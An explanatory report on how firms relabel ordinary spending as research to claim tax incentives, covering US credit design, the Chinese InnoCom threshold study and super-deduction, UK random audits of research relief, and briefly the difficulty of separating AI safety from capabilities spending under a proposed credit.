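# Relabeling Ordinary Spending as Research to Claim Tax Incentives, from Corporate R&amp;D to AI Safety

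## Why a research subsidy rewards relabeling

Research tax incentives reduce a firm's taxes when it spends money on research and development (R&D). The United States introduced one in 1981, and Canada, France, China and many other countries have their own. Because the reduction grows with the research spending a firm reports, a firm can lower its taxes further either by doing more research or by reporting other spending as research without changing the work it does. Economists call the second practice relabeling.

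The case for subsidising research rests on spillovers. A firm that discovers something rarely keeps the whole benefit, because competitors copy it and other people apply it to problems the firm never considered. In *Tax Incentives for Research & Development*, Rao and Simcoe (2026) give the example of a project that costs $10, would earn the firm $4 and would be worth $20 to society. No firm will pay for it alone, but a $6 credit cuts the firm's cost to $4, and society gains overall. Rao and Simcoe judge that private research remains far below the level that is best for society, even though US businesses spent $824 billion on it in 2024. An office lease or an advertising campaign has few such spillovers, so a research credit paid on one moves money from the state to the firm and gives the public almost nothing in return.

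### What the tax rules accept as research

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, a guide to collecting research statistics, defines research as work that is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Tax rules vary by country, but their core idea is systematic work to resolve a technical uncertainty. In the United States, the work must aim at a new or improved product or process, draw on engineering or the physical, biological or computer sciences, begin with uncertainty about how to reach the goal, and proceed by trying out alternatives. The rules exclude routine testing, quality control, maintenance, styling and anything done after the product is on sale.

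A paint company that tries thirty resins to find a coating that survives seawater is doing research, provided it does not know in advance which will work. Checking each batch before it leaves the factory is quality control, and choosing next year's colours is styling. One chemist may do all three in the same week, in the same laboratory and on one salary.

### How governments pay

The simplest incentive is a tax credit on all qualifying spending, meaning everything the rules accept as research. The credit cuts the firm's tax bill by a fixed percentage of that spending. Rao and Simcoe report rates of 15% in Canada, or 35% on the first $3 million, and 30% in France on spending up to €100 million. A firm gets the same credit for a dollar of relabeled spending as for a dollar of real research.

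An incremental credit pays only on spending above a baseline, so that the state does not reward research the firm would have done anyway. The United States uses this form, and firms there choose between a regular credit of 20% and an alternative credit of 14% (Congressional Research Service, *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit*, 2026). The baseline for the 14% credit is half the firm's average qualifying spending over the previous three years, which reduces the reward for relabeling. A dollar relabeled once earns 14 cents now, but it also raises the baseline by about 17 cents in each of the next three years, which reduces the firm's later credits by 7 cents in total. The original 1981 credit had a rate of 25% and a baseline equal to the whole three-year average (Rao, *Do Tax Credits Stimulate R&D Spending?*, 2013). Under that credit, a firm that relabeled a dollar once,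 and whose spending stayed between one and two times its baseline, lost the full 25 cents in later credits within three years and gained only the interest.

A super-deduction lets a firm deduct more than 100% of its research spending from taxable profit. Australia introduced a 150% deduction in 1985, and *How Effective are Fiscal Incentives for R&D?* (Hall and van Reenen, 1999) describes its later history. A firm can usually deduct an ordinary dollar of expense anyway, so relabeling it as research under a 150% deduction adds only 50 cents of deduction, which saves 15 cents in tax at a 30% rate and 10 cents at 20%.

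Some governments instead cut the tax rate on a firm's whole profit once its research spending passes a threshold, which economists call a notch. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied one such threshold in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*. Before 2008, according to their summary on VoxEU, a Chinese firm that spent more than 5% of its sales on research could pay tax at 15% instead of the normal 33%. For example, a firm with $1,000 million in sales, $100 million in profit and $45 million in research spending could cut its tax bill from $33 million to $15 million by relabeling a little over $5 million of other spending. That saves more than $3 for every relabeled dollar, though relabeling more would save nothing further.

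### Real research, relabeling, invention and error

When reported research rises after a government introduces an incentive, some of the increase may be the additional research the government wanted. Some may be relabeling, in which a firm describes real spending on other work as research. A firm can also invent spending, but records held by other parties help to expose this. Chen and colleagues could rule out invented spending in their Chinese data partly because the value-added tax system gives the authorities third-party reports of what firms buy. That kind of check doesn't catch relabeling, because the invoices and payslips are genuine, so an auditor has to establish what the money was for.

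Firms also make wrong claims by honest mistake. The Office of Technology Assessment, then an advisory agency of the US Congress, found the American definition of qualifying research vague and contentious in its 1995 paper *The Effectiveness of R&E Tax Credits*. Most audits depended largely on how to divide employees' time between research and duties such as management, production or marketing, and firms often lacked the documents to support their division. The firm's advisers and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, often negotiated the outcome. In the first half of the 1980s, IRS agents proposed cuts in 79% of the credit claims they audited, with an average net reduction of nearly 20%. These figures don't measure how common relabeling was, because they come from a survey of examiners, cover only the claims that the IRS chose to audit, and mix deliberate relabeling with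 mistakes and with cases where the firm may have been right.

Hall and van Reenen use the word "relabelling" more broadly than the definition above, to include correct reclassification. Before an incentive exists, a firm may not care whether it books a cost as research or as general expense. Afterwards it has a reason to go through its accounts and classify everything related to research correctly. The resulting claim is valid, but reported research goes up and actual research does not, so in the statistics the change looks the same as false relabeling.

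### A simple model of the firm's choice

Suppose a firm moves an amount M of ordinary spending into its research claim, and the subsidy rate is s. The firm gains sM but bears a cost of kM²/2, which represents paperwork, the risk that an audit ends in repayment and a penalty, and damage to its reputation. A larger k makes this cost rise faster. Squaring M reflects the assumption that a firm relabels the easiest items first. It can defend claiming the laboratory manager's whole salary without much trouble, the patent lawyer's with more, and the canteen's budget hardly at all.

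The firm's net gain is sM − kM²/2. Each additional relabeled dollar brings in s and costs kM, so the firm stops where the two are equal, at M = s/k. Its net gain is then s²/(2k). The table gives three worked cases, in millions of dollars.

| Subsidy rate s | Cost parameter k | Amount relabeled M | Credit received | Cost to the firm | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.005 | 50 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
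| 0.50 | 0.005 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 0.010 | 25 | 6.25 | 3.13 | 3.13 |

Doubling the subsidy rate doubles the amount relabeled and quadruples the firm's net gain. Doubling k, for instance through stricter audits, halves both the amount and the gain. A government that doubles its credit rate must therefore double k to keep the amount relabeled the same.

The model also shows why firms relabel at any subsidy rate above zero. With a 25% credit, an extra dollar of real research costs the firm 75 cents, so the firm will spend it only if it expects at least 75 cents back. The first relabeled dollar costs next to nothing and brings in 25 cents, so even a firm with no good research ideas left can gain by relabeling.

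Real firms depart from this picture. Many managers will not misreport, however much their firm would gain. Preparing a claim also has a fixed cost for advisers and record-keeping, and a firm will not claim if its net gain is smaller than that cost. Rao and Simcoe make a similar point about the credit in general, noting that large firms can more easily cover the fixed cost of tax planning and that US corporations with receipts above $250 million claim more than 85% of federal research credits. A loss-making firm also gets nothing from a credit until it owes tax, unless the credit is refundable, meaning that the firm can take it as cash or set it against other taxes.

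### What relabeling costs the state

Suppose a 25% credit on all qualifying spending leads a firm to raise its real research from $100 million to $110 million. The state pays 25% of $110 million, or $27.5 million, for $10 million of new research, so each extra dollar of research costs the state $2.75. If the firm also relabels $50 million of ordinary spending, as in the first row of the table, it claims the credit on $160 million. The state then pays $40 million, and each extra dollar of research costs it $4.00.

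In the official figures, research has risen by $60 million for an outlay of $40 million, an apparent cost of 67 cents per extra dollar of research. An evaluator who took reported spending at face value would underestimate the true cost by a factor of six.

An incremental credit costs the state less without relabeling, but relabeling raises its cost by a larger proportion. If the baseline is exactly $100 million, the state pays only $2.5 million for the same $10 million of new research, or 25 cents per extra dollar. If the firm also relabels $50 million of ordinary spending, the state pays $15 million, or $1.50 per extra dollar of new research.

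Rao and Simcoe cite two reviews that both conclude that a dollar of lost tax brings roughly a dollar of extra research, a much better return than in the example above. Such studies generally measure the research that firms report, so any relabeling makes the credit look more effective than it is. The size of this distortion is unsettled. Chen and colleagues estimate that relabeling accounts for 24.2% of reported research in their Chinese data. Rao and Simcoe treat that as a likely upper bound for countries with weaker incentives and stronger audits, and they note that a similar test by Agrawal and colleagues, including Simcoe, could not reject the hypothesis of no relabeling. Some relabeling does not by itself make a subsidy a bad bargain, since a government can sensibly pay more than a dollar for a dollar of research if the spillovers are large enough.

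### Early evidence

Economists ran into the problem as soon as the US credit began. Eisner, Albert and Sullivan (1984) found that qualifying research grew 25.7 percentage points faster than non-qualifying research between 1980 and 1981, the credit's first year, but that the gap was no longer statistically significant in 1982. Hall's *R&D Tax Policy During the 1980s* (1993) reports that they found no reliable sign, across 592 firms, that the credit had raised total research. Mansfield and Switzer (1985) studied the effects of such incentives on a sample of 55 Canadian firms in *The effects of R&D tax credits and allowances in Canada*.

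The American data have two possible explanations. Firms may have relabeled existing spending, or they may have shifted real work towards research that qualified for the credit, as Congress intended. Hall and van Reenen think the change was fast enough to suggest that at least part of it was relabeling. Rao cautions that the comparison assumes qualifying and non-qualifying research would have grown at the same pace without the credit, but firms that do a lot of qualifying research may have been growing faster anyway.

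### Why the question now arises for AI safety

Some proposals would give tax credits for AI safety work, which is meant to prevent AI models from causing harm. Under a general research credit, firms and the tax authority argue over where research ends and ordinary business begins. A safety credit would need a line within research, between safety work and capabilities work (work meant to make a model more able or useful), and the same engineers can do both.

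Much of the cost is compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, and one pool of chips can serve many projects. Tax authorities have less experience with compute than with payroll. In 1992, wages made up 62% of qualifying research spending in the United States and computer rental 0.4%, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. In the model's terms, an AI developer would have a lot of spending that closely resembles the subsidised kind, and probably a low k, because outsiders can seldom see what a given hour of chip time was for.

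## How Chinese firms moved overhead into research to reach a tax threshold

The Chinese government gives firms a large tax cut if they report a certain amount of research spending, and Chinese tax returns list research separately from other overhead. Chen and colleagues used both facts to look for relabeling at the threshold, where it saves firms the most tax.

The tax cut comes from a programme called InnoCom, under which the state certifies companies as high-tech enterprises and taxes their whole profit at 15%. Before 2008 only Chinese-owned firms faced the normal 33% rate, while foreign-owned firms paid between 15% and 24% and had little use for a certificate. A 2008 reform set a single rate of 25%. Since then a certificate has saved a firm ten yuan of tax on every hundred yuan of profit, whoever owns it.

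The reform also replaced the single 5% threshold for research intensity (research spending divided by sales) with three: 6% for small firms, with sales below 50 million yuan (about $7.75 million), 4% for medium firms, with sales up to 200 million yuan, and 3% for large firms. An applicant also had to earn 60% of its sales from high-tech products, have a workforce with 30% college graduates and 10% researchers, and pass a special audit, all over the previous three accounting years. Chen and colleagues think that firms could easily influence some of these conditions, such as which products counted as high-tech, and that tax officials had trouble checking the make-up of a firm's staff. Meeting the conditions still cost money, which kept out some firms that already did nearly enough research.

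### Why overhead was the easy source

Under the Chinese accounting standards of the period, research was a subcategory of administrative expenses, alongside administrative salaries, business travel and office equipment. A firm could therefore move a manager's salary into research without changing its total administrative expenses or its profit. Tax officials and company executives told Chen and colleagues that this was the most likely form of misreporting. If a company budgets its research at 3% of sales and then sells more than it expected, it ends the year below the threshold. By then it is too late to do more research, but the company can still reclassify some overhead.

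Suppose a manufacturer has sales of 300 million yuan, a profit of 20 million and 6.6 million of real research spending, or 2.2% of sales. As a large firm, it needs 3%, or 9 million, to qualify for the lower tax rate. Its accountants move 2.4 million yuan of managers' pay and travel costs into research. The profit is still 20 million, but the yearly tax on it falls from 5 million to 3 million, a saving of 83 fen (hundredths of a yuan) for each relabeled yuan. Moving only 2.3 million would have saved nothing, because the firm would still have been below 3%.

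### Bunching at the threshold

The tax returns cover about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Only 8% of them reported any research spending, and half of those reported less than about 1.5% of sales. Administrative expenses were 5.8% of sales at the median manufacturer, so a typical firm had more than enough overhead to cover a shortfall in research spending of one or two percentage points.

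Chen and colleagues plotted how many firms reported each level of research intensity in 2011. Small firms bunched at 6%, medium firms at 4% and large firms at 3%, and no group bunched at another group's threshold. The pattern also changed with the law. In 2006 and 2007, before the reform, firms bunched only at 5%. Large foreign-owned firms did not bunch then, but bunched at 3% after they lost their old tax privileges. Rounding habits or an industry's technology could hardly produce spikes that follow the tax rules so closely.

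To measure the effect, the researchers had to estimate the distribution that would have existed without the programme, which economists call the counterfactual. They sorted firms into narrow bins of research intensity and fitted this equation:

cⱼ = β₀ + β₁dⱼ + β₂dⱼ² + … + βₚdⱼᵖ + γⱼ · 1[d⁻ ≤ dⱼ ≤ d⁺] + νⱼ

Here cⱼ is the number of firms in bin j, dⱼ is the research intensity of that bin, and νⱼ is random error. The β terms form a smooth curve. The expression in square brackets equals 1 for bins between d⁻ and d⁺, the range where the threshold might have changed what firms reported, and 0 elsewhere. Each bin inside the range has its own γⱼ, which accounts for any gap between the data and the curve, so only firms outside the range determine the curve's shape. Dropping the γ terms gives the counterfactual number of firms in each bin. A statistical procedure picks d⁻, d⁺ and the degree p of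 the curve. The curve must contain as many firms inside the range as the data do, because the programme changes the research intensity firms report but not the number of firms.

The rise in reported research is the percentage by which the average intensity that firms in the range reported exceeds the average implied by the curve. If the curve implied 2.4% and firms reported 3.0%, the rise would be 25%.

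| Firm size | Threshold | Rise in reported research, 2009 | Rise in reported research, 2011 | Firms that could have moved up but did not, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6% | 5.4% | 10.3% | 79.6% |
| Medium | 4% | 17.0% | 17.2% | 57.4% |
| Large | 3% | 15.6% | 24.5% | 49.9% |

These averages include firms that did not respond, so the firms that did respond raised their figures by more. The estimate for medium firms in 2011 is imprecise, with a standard error of 9.7 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for large firms.

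The method's weakness is that nobody can observe how firms would have been distributed without the threshold. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise using as a guide the distribution of large foreign-owned firms before 2008, for which the programme had little appeal. They got similar results, and they found no effect when they applied the method where no threshold existed.

### The drop in other overhead

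Reported research spending rises by the same amount whether a firm hires an engineer or reclassifies a manager with the same salary as a researcher. But reclassifying the manager also removes his salary from the firm's other administrative expenses, while hiring the engineer gives the firm no particular reason to spend less on management.

Chen and colleagues found that other administrative expenses dropped abruptly at each size group's threshold. The drop was 0.8% of sales for large firms, equal to 26% of the research they needed to report. It was 1.3% of sales for medium firms, about a third of what they needed, and 1.4% for small firms, about a quarter. Firms showed no drop at the thresholds for other size groups. The researchers also did not find firms shifting costs from outside the administrative category.

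Research intensity is research spending divided by sales, so a firm could also reach a threshold by under-reporting sales, or by inflating them to enter a larger size group with a lower threshold. Sales did not jump at the research thresholds, and firms did not cluster just above 50 million or 200 million yuan. Third-party invoices make sales hard to falsify, and Chen and colleagues suggest that managers dislike reporting low sales because others use sales to judge their performance.

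### From the drop to an estimate of 24.2%

Firms that choose to reach the threshold differ from firms that do not, so the size of the drop is not an estimate of relabeling. A company may apply because it is productive, has good projects or finds the paperwork easy, and it might have had lower overhead anyway. Chen and colleagues say that the raw drop is not causal. In a separate calculation, they compared the average overhead of all firms in the affected range with the average predicted from firms outside it. This method avoids comparing firms that moved up with those that stayed behind, and it also showed a significant fall in overhead.

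They then modeled a firm that decides how much real research to do, knowing that research will make it more productive later, and whether to report enough to qualify for the lower tax rate. Reaching the threshold involves certification costs and, for a firm with few promising projects, a high cost of expanding its research. Relabeling avoids some of these costs but risks punishment. In the model, the expected cost of relabeling per yuan of reported research is (e^(ηδ) − 1)/η, where δ is the share of reported research that is relabeled and η determines how quickly the cost rises with δ.

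The researchers estimate η, which sets how quickly the cost of relabeling rises, at about 6.8. At that value, relabeling a little more costs about twice as much when a tenth of the reported figure is already relabeled as when none is, and more than five times as much when a quarter is. A firm can therefore pad its figure slightly at little risk, but one far below the threshold would have to take a serious risk to reach it.

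To estimate the model, they simulated 30,000 firms many times and looked for the parameter values that made the simulated firms resemble real large firms, which do more than 80% of the research. The simulated firms had to match the spread of research intensities, the higher productivity of firms above the threshold, and the drop in overhead. They estimate that relabeling makes up 24.2% of reported research on average. The share is 4.3% for a firm at the tenth percentile and 42.3% at the ninetieth, and the firms with the poorest research opportunities relabel most.

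In the model, a firm that does not aim for the threshold has no reason to misreport. The 24.2% therefore applies only to large firms that raise their reported research to the threshold because of the tax cut, not to all the research that Chinese companies report.

The programme also increased real research, by 16.4% at the median firm that moved up to the threshold. This was partly because a lower tax rate lets a firm keep more of what its research earns, and partly because a firm that does more real research faces less risk on the relabeled part of its claim. The model implies that doubling real research raises productivity by 9%.

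Earlier versions of the work gave other figures, partly because they measured different things. In a 2017 summary, Chen and colleagues attributed 45% of the increase in research intensity to relabeling. The VoxEU summary of the 2018 version attributes about 30% of the increase in reported research to it, whereas the 24.2% figure is a share of all reported research. Relabeling is a larger share of the increase than of the total. If the manufacturer with 300 million yuan in sales would have done 5.7 million yuan of research without the programme, its real research rose by about 16%. Relabeling is then 27% of the 9 million yuan it reports, but 73% of the 3.3 million yuan increase. The state gives up 2 million yuan a year and gets 0.9 million yuan of new research, a cost of 2.2 yuan for each extra yuan. If the whole reported increase were real, the cost would be 61 fen.

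### Whether the missing overhead became real research

The drop in overhead has by far the greatest influence on the estimated cost of relabeling, so the estimate depends heavily on what caused the drop. Chen and colleagues concede that there are other possible explanations. A firm may have moved real resources, for example by cutting office staff and hiring technicians. It may also have found research that its accountants had never recorded as such, a correct reclassification that Hall and van Reenen include in their broader use of "relabeling". Both would cause a drop at the right threshold for each size group, so the absence of a drop at other groups' thresholds doesn't rule them out.

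The researchers tested how much this could matter by assuming that a quarter of the drop was real and estimating the model again. Relabeling came out slightly more costly, and their other estimates did not change. But a tax return can't show whether the right figure is a quarter, a tenth or a half. By a rough calculation for large firms, relabeling supplied about 20% of the research they needed if a quarter of the 0.8-point drop was real, and about 13% if half was real.

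The interviews with officials and executives and the location of the drop in overhead both favour relabeling as the main explanation. Certified firms well above the threshold go through the same audit and should record their research just as fully, yet Chen and colleagues found no systematic difference in overhead away from the threshold. Firms that really replaced managers with engineers to qualify would look the same in the data as firms that relabeled, so the 24.2% estimate may be somewhat too high.

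### When a threshold beats a plain credit

Standard tax advice warns against notches, because two nearly identical firms can end up with very different tax bills. Chen and colleagues used their model to compare InnoCom with a credit of 20% on research above a baseline, similar to the regular American credit. They calculated the tax the state gives up relative to the real research it gains. This ratio is about 2.5 for InnoCom and only 0.15 for the credit if nobody relabels, since the credit is worth 15 fen per yuan after tax and the model sets the baseline at what the firm would have spent anyway. If relabeling were as risky under the credit as under InnoCom, the model's firms would not relabel at all, and the credit would give up far less tax for the research gained.

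They argue, however, that relabeling would be less risky for firms under a credit. Any firm can claim a credit, so the tax authority has to spread its audits across all firms, while under InnoCom it can concentrate on the smaller group that applies for certificates. If firms also relabeled 24% of their reported research under the credit, its cost ratio would rise to 4.13, worse than InnoCom's. The two policies have the same cost ratio when firms relabel 13.85% under the credit.

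The formula for the credit's cost ratio shows why relabeling does so much damage:

cost ratio = 0.15 × [1 + δ/(1 − δ) × R/ΔR]

R is the firm's real research and ΔR is the part the credit caused. The state pays for relabeled overhead in proportion to all of the firm's research, but it gains only the increase. With δ = 0.24 and a ratio of 4.13, R is about 84 times ΔR, so the credit raises real research by about 1.2%.

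That is a very weak response, about 24 fen of new research for each yuan of lost tax, whereas the reviews that Rao and Simcoe cite found roughly a dollar of research for each dollar of lost tax. The case for a notch is therefore strongest where firms have few good projects to expand and auditors are scarce. This comparison has to assume how much easier relabeling becomes when audits are spread thinly, because the Chinese data contain no such credit to measure it from.

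In the simulations, a 6% threshold with a 17% tax rate produces about as much new research as the existing 3% threshold with a 15% rate. It does so at a lower cost because only firms with better prospects try to reach the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 2% draws in firms whose cost of expanding research is almost twice as high on average. A deeper tax cut produces more research but also more relabeling. With the threshold at 6%, cutting the preferential rate from 21% to 10% raises the relabeled share by almost ten percentage points.

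Chen and colleagues also calculate that InnoCom would reduce welfare by 0.14% if research had no spillovers. Almost all of this loss comes from certification and relabeling costs, which use up resources, whereas the tax cut mostly transfers money. The programme breaks even if doubling research across all research-performing firms makes each of them 6.9% more productive through spillovers. Other studies estimate that figure at about 20%, which would produce a welfare gain of 0.27%.

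### The super-deduction

China also has a super-deduction, which applies from the first yuan a firm spends on research. *Tax to the aid of innovation and entrepreneurship in China*, by Garcia, Yang and colleagues, explains that in 2016 a firm could deduct 150% of its research costs from taxable profit. The government has since raised the deduction to 200%.

China raised its extra tax deduction for research spending in stages. The rate rose to 75% in January 2018 and to 100% for firms generally in October 2022, according to Ding (2026) in *International Tax 2026*. Manufacturers got the 100% rate earlier, in January 2021, according to the Ningguo Tax Bureau's taxpayer guide, *减税降费政策操作指南（五）* (2021). Small technology firms got it in January 2022, according to a similar guide from the Chongqing Municipal Government, *退税减税降费政策操作指南（八）*. The 100% rate is now a long-term arrangement, according to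 the State Taxation Administration's *研发费用税前加计扣除新政指引*, which also lists the industries that can't claim: tobacco, hotels and catering, wholesale and retail, property, leasing and business services, and entertainment. Deloitte (2025) gives a higher rate of 120% for chipmakers and certain other sectors from 2023 to 2027.

| Extra deduction | Who could claim it, and from when | Tax saved per yuan of research at a 25% tax rate | Tax saved at a 15% rate |
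|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Eligible firms, as of 2016 | 12.5 fen | 7.5 fen |
| 75% | Eligible firms, 2018 | 18.75 fen | 11.25 fen |
| 100% | Manufacturers, 2021; small technology firms and then all other eligible firms, 2022 | 25 fen | 15 fen |
| 120% | Chipmakers and certain other sectors, 2023 to 2027 | 30 fen | 18 fen |

In the simple model of the firm's choice, raising the tax saving from 12.5 to 25 fen doubles relabeling unless k also doubles. Most Chinese tax incentives work by self-assessment, Ding notes, so the firm decides whether it qualifies, claims the deduction without advance certification, and keeps the documents in case officials ask. In 2016 officials planned to audit 20% of claims, according to Garcia and colleagues.

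For 2024, 615,000 firms deducted an extra 3.32 trillion yuan, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. If all of them had enough profit to use the deduction, it would save them between 0.5 and 0.83 trillion yuan in tax, depending on how many pay the 15% rate. Auditing a fifth of the claims would mean 123,000 audits a year. Total deductions were 25.5% higher than in 2021, partly because some firms' deduction rate rose from 75% to 100%, which let them deduct a third more for the same research.

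The rules also let firms lawfully move some overhead into research. According to Garcia and colleagues, changes from 2016 let a firm claim half the depreciation on a machine it uses for research half the time, and include project managers and support staff who contribute to a project. "Other" costs such as travel and meetings may make up no more than 10% of the total.

### How far the 2008–2011 findings apply today

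The threshold that firms responded to is still largely in place. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Measures for the Administration of High-tech Enterprise Accreditation* (2024), an English text of the national rules in force since 2016, keeps it at 4% for medium firms and 3% for large ones and lowers it to 5% for small firms. The ratio compares total research spending with total sales over three years, and a certificate lasts three years. The staffing rule is now easier to meet, since it requires 10% scientific and technical staff and sets no separate quota for graduates. Garcia and colleagues add that the 2016 guidance for the high-tech certificate raised the cap on "other" costs from 10% to 20% of research spending, which gives firms more room to include such overhead.

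Enforcement looks stricter on paper. Firms now report every year on their research spending, staff and revenue. A firm that commits serious fraud in its application loses its certificate and the tax benefits it has received since the year of the fraud. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Science and Technology's *Notice on high-tech enterprise accreditation and management in 2026* (2026) adds to these penalties an entry in the firm's credit record, and says that officials will inspect some applicants at random. Applicants must also compare their figures with their tax returns and explain any difference.

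The comparison with tax returns catches a firm that reports 9 million yuan of research to the science office and 6.6 million to the tax office, but not one that reports an inflated 9 million to both. The super-deduction gives firms a reason to report the higher figure to both. Each applicant must also submit an audit report from an outside accounting or tax firm, which the applicant chooses and pays. The Shanghai notice sets minimum standards for these firms, including at least three years in business, more than 20 staff and a clean recent record. How often officials detect relabeling and withdraw certificates for it matters more than the wording of the penalties, but on this Garcia and colleagues say only that some regions had compliance problems in the early years and that most had improved by 2016.

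The larger change is that relabeling now saves a firm a lot of tax even if it has no hope of a certificate. Under the current rules, the manufacturer with 300 million yuan in sales would pay 3.35 million in tax if it reported its 6.6 million of research honestly. If it relabeled 2.4 million of other spending and gained a certificate, it would pay 1.65 million, saving 1.7 million. Without the certificate, the same relabeling would still save it 0.6 million. A firm already above the threshold saves 15 fen in tax for each further yuan it relabels.

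Some provinces also pay grants based on the research spending that firms claim for the super-deduction. Under the Fujian Department of Science and Technology's *福建省企业研发经费投入奖补实施细则* (2026), technology firms can receive 6% of the yearly increase in that spending, up to 6 million yuan a year each.

Firms probably still bunch at 3% and 4%, since the tax cut and those thresholds haven't changed, and small firms now have reason to bunch at 5%. The 24.2% figure is less likely to apply now, because it measures relabeling by large manufacturers trying to reach a threshold under the accounting rules of 2008 to 2011. The super-deduction has no threshold, so firms can relabel spending to claim it at any research intensity, and counting firms around 3% would miss most of that relabeling.

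## How lightly checked claims and paid advisers inflated research relief in the UK

The UK's research relief, like China's super-deduction, has no threshold around which economists could look for bunching. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, measured wrong claims more directly by auditing a random sample. The first sample, for 2020–21, had an error rate more than four times the one HMRC had previously published.

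### Why a claim cost so little to make

Until April 2024 the UK had two research tax relief schemes, one for small and medium-sized companies and an expenditure credit used mainly by large ones. Both either lowered a company's tax bill or gave it a credit that HMRC paid in cash. In 2021–22, smaller companies that reported between £100,000 and £250,000 of research spending claimed about £42,000 on average.

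To qualify, a project had to seek an advance in science or technology and tackle an uncertainty that a professional in the field could not easily resolve (HMRC, 2023). But HMRC did not require companies to describe the project, and before August 2023 around half of claimants sent no supporting information, according to HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024). In 2020–21 HMRC had around 100 people working on compliance for research claims and received nearly 90,000 claims, about 900 for each person. Staff ran a quick risk check on every claim but could examine only a limited number in detail, and HMRC aimed to pay 85% of payable claims within 40 days.

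Claims more than doubled between 2015–16 and 2020–21, from 43,665 to 89,300, while total relief rose from £4.0 billion to £6.6 billion. The average claim therefore fell from about £92,000 to £74,000, which suggests many new claimants were small.

### Advisers on commission

More than 90% of claimants use an agent, such as an accountant, to deal with HMRC, and about half use a specialist in research claims. HMRC does not regulate tax agents. Some specialists looked for clients in trades that do little or no research, and took a share of whatever the client received.

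HMRC gives the example of a small restaurant. An agent who knows little about the business asks a few questions and suggests that developing recipes counts as research. The restaurant receives £4,000 in relief and pays the agent £1,600. A year later HMRC rejects the claim, and the restaurant must repay the whole £4,000 with interest.

An agent on commission covers the fixed cost that would otherwise keep many small firms from claiming, and carries little of the risk because the company remains responsible for its own tax. Before interest and penalties, the restaurant gains on average unless the chance of rejection is above 60%. The agent keeps the £1,600 fee even if the claim is rejected, unless the client recovers it.

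Agents could also have HMRC send the money to them first, through nominee bank accounts. More than 90% of the claims that were fraudulent or showed some markers of fraud used these accounts.

In July 2023 HMRC wrote to about 7,500 care home companies to explain what counts as research and what to do if an agent offered to submit a speculative claim for a high commission. It also lists childcare providers, personal trainers, wholesalers, retailers, pubs and restaurants as at risk of such offers. Some agents falsely advertised themselves as HMRC-approved. The House of Lords' *More expertise and resource are required within HMRC* (2023) reports evidence that rogue advisers had often talked small companies into invalid claims, and that organised criminals had attacked the relief on a large scale. By mid-2023 HMRC had blocked £85 million of fraudulent claims, some in the names of hijacked businesses,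 and arrested nine people.

HMRC's audits give only limited support to the idea that specialist advisers caused the wrong claims. In 2020–21, 25% of the money claimed with a specialist's help was in error, against 24% for other claims. The gap widened in 2021–22 to 28% against 21%, and among companies reporting £100,000 to £250,000 of spending it was 57% against 11%. Most companies without a specialist had an ordinary agent, so these figures mainly compare two kinds of adviser. Specialists may also have attracted companies with weaker claims. Companies without a specialist still wrongly claimed about £500 million in 2021–22.

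### What the random audits found

A tax authority that audits only suspicious claims has to guess how many of the others are wrong. If it audits a random sample, it can use the error rate it finds to estimate the rate across all claims. HMRC does this through its Mandatory Random Enquiry Programme.

HMRC had estimated that companies wrongly claimed 3.6% of the relief for 2020–21, or £336 million. After auditing a random sample of 500 claims from small and medium-sized companies, it raised the estimate to 16.7%, or £1.13 billion. For the small-firm scheme alone, the rate rose from 5.5% to 24.4%. The amount rose less steeply than the rate because the old estimate implies total relief of about £9.3 billion and the new one about £6.8 billion. Large businesses were not in the sample, so HMRC estimated their errors from past claims and audit results.

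The second programme covered 2021–22 and produced similar results. Of the £7.6 billion claimed, £1.34 billion (17.6%) was claimed incorrectly. The incorrect share was 25.8% in the small-firm scheme and 4.6% in the expenditure credit. Among claims from small and medium-sized companies, 49% were fully correct and 30% involved no qualifying research. In the remaining 21%, the company had done some research but claimed too much. Officers found indicators of fraud in fewer than 10% of claims, which accounted for around 5% of the value claimed.

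| Main trade of the company | Value claimed, 2021–22 (£ million) | Claims with no qualifying research | Share of value wrongly claimed | Amount wrongly claimed (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodation and catering | 20 | 57% | 91% | 20 |
| Wholesale and retail | 200 | 33% | 64% | 130 |
| Other services | 370 | 38% | 44% | 170 |
| Finance | 270 | 44% | 38% | 110 |
| Construction | 370 | 22% | 27% | 100 |
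| Administration | 200 | 44% | 26% | 50 |
| Information | 1,800 | 26% | 22% | 410 |
| Professional services | 760 | 28% | 20% | 150 |
| Manufacturing | 1,160 | 26% | 15% | 180 |

Almost everything restaurants and hotels claimed was wrong, but stopping all their claims would have saved only about £20 million. The information sector, which includes software companies, had a lower error rate than average but claimed so much that it still accounted for nearly a third of the money wrongly claimed.

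Companies that reported less than £100,000 of research spending made 58% of the claims but only about 15% of the errors by value. Among companies that reported more than £1 million, 75% of claims were fully correct and only 12% of the value was wrong, but that 12% came to £290 million. First-time claimants got 64% of the value wrong, compared with 21% for experienced ones.

The figures for each group are rough because they come from a small part of the sample. Between the first programme and the second, the error rate for the information sector fell from 35% to 22%, and the rate for the smallest claims, those on spending under £10,000, fell from 78% to 37%. The overall rate for small and medium-sized companies barely changed, so much of the change within groups is probably due to chance.

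### How much of the error was relabeling

HMRC uses "error and fraud" to cover honest mistakes, carelessness and deliberate deception. A restaurant owner who claims real spending on recipes as research has relabeled it if they knew it didn't qualify, but has made a mistake if they believed an agent who said it did. An HMRC officer can establish that a new sauce is not an advance in science, but can seldom establish what the owner believed.

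The claims with no qualifying research probably include all of these, along with some invented spending and some borderline projects that another officer might have accepted. The partly wrong claims look more like those of the Chinese manufacturers that added overhead to their real research spending. HMRC's example of a common error is a company claiming for costs that were not part of a qualifying project, which is how relabeling would look to an outsider. In the first programme, HMRC attributed only 2% of cases to companies that made a genuine attempt but misread the technical rules.

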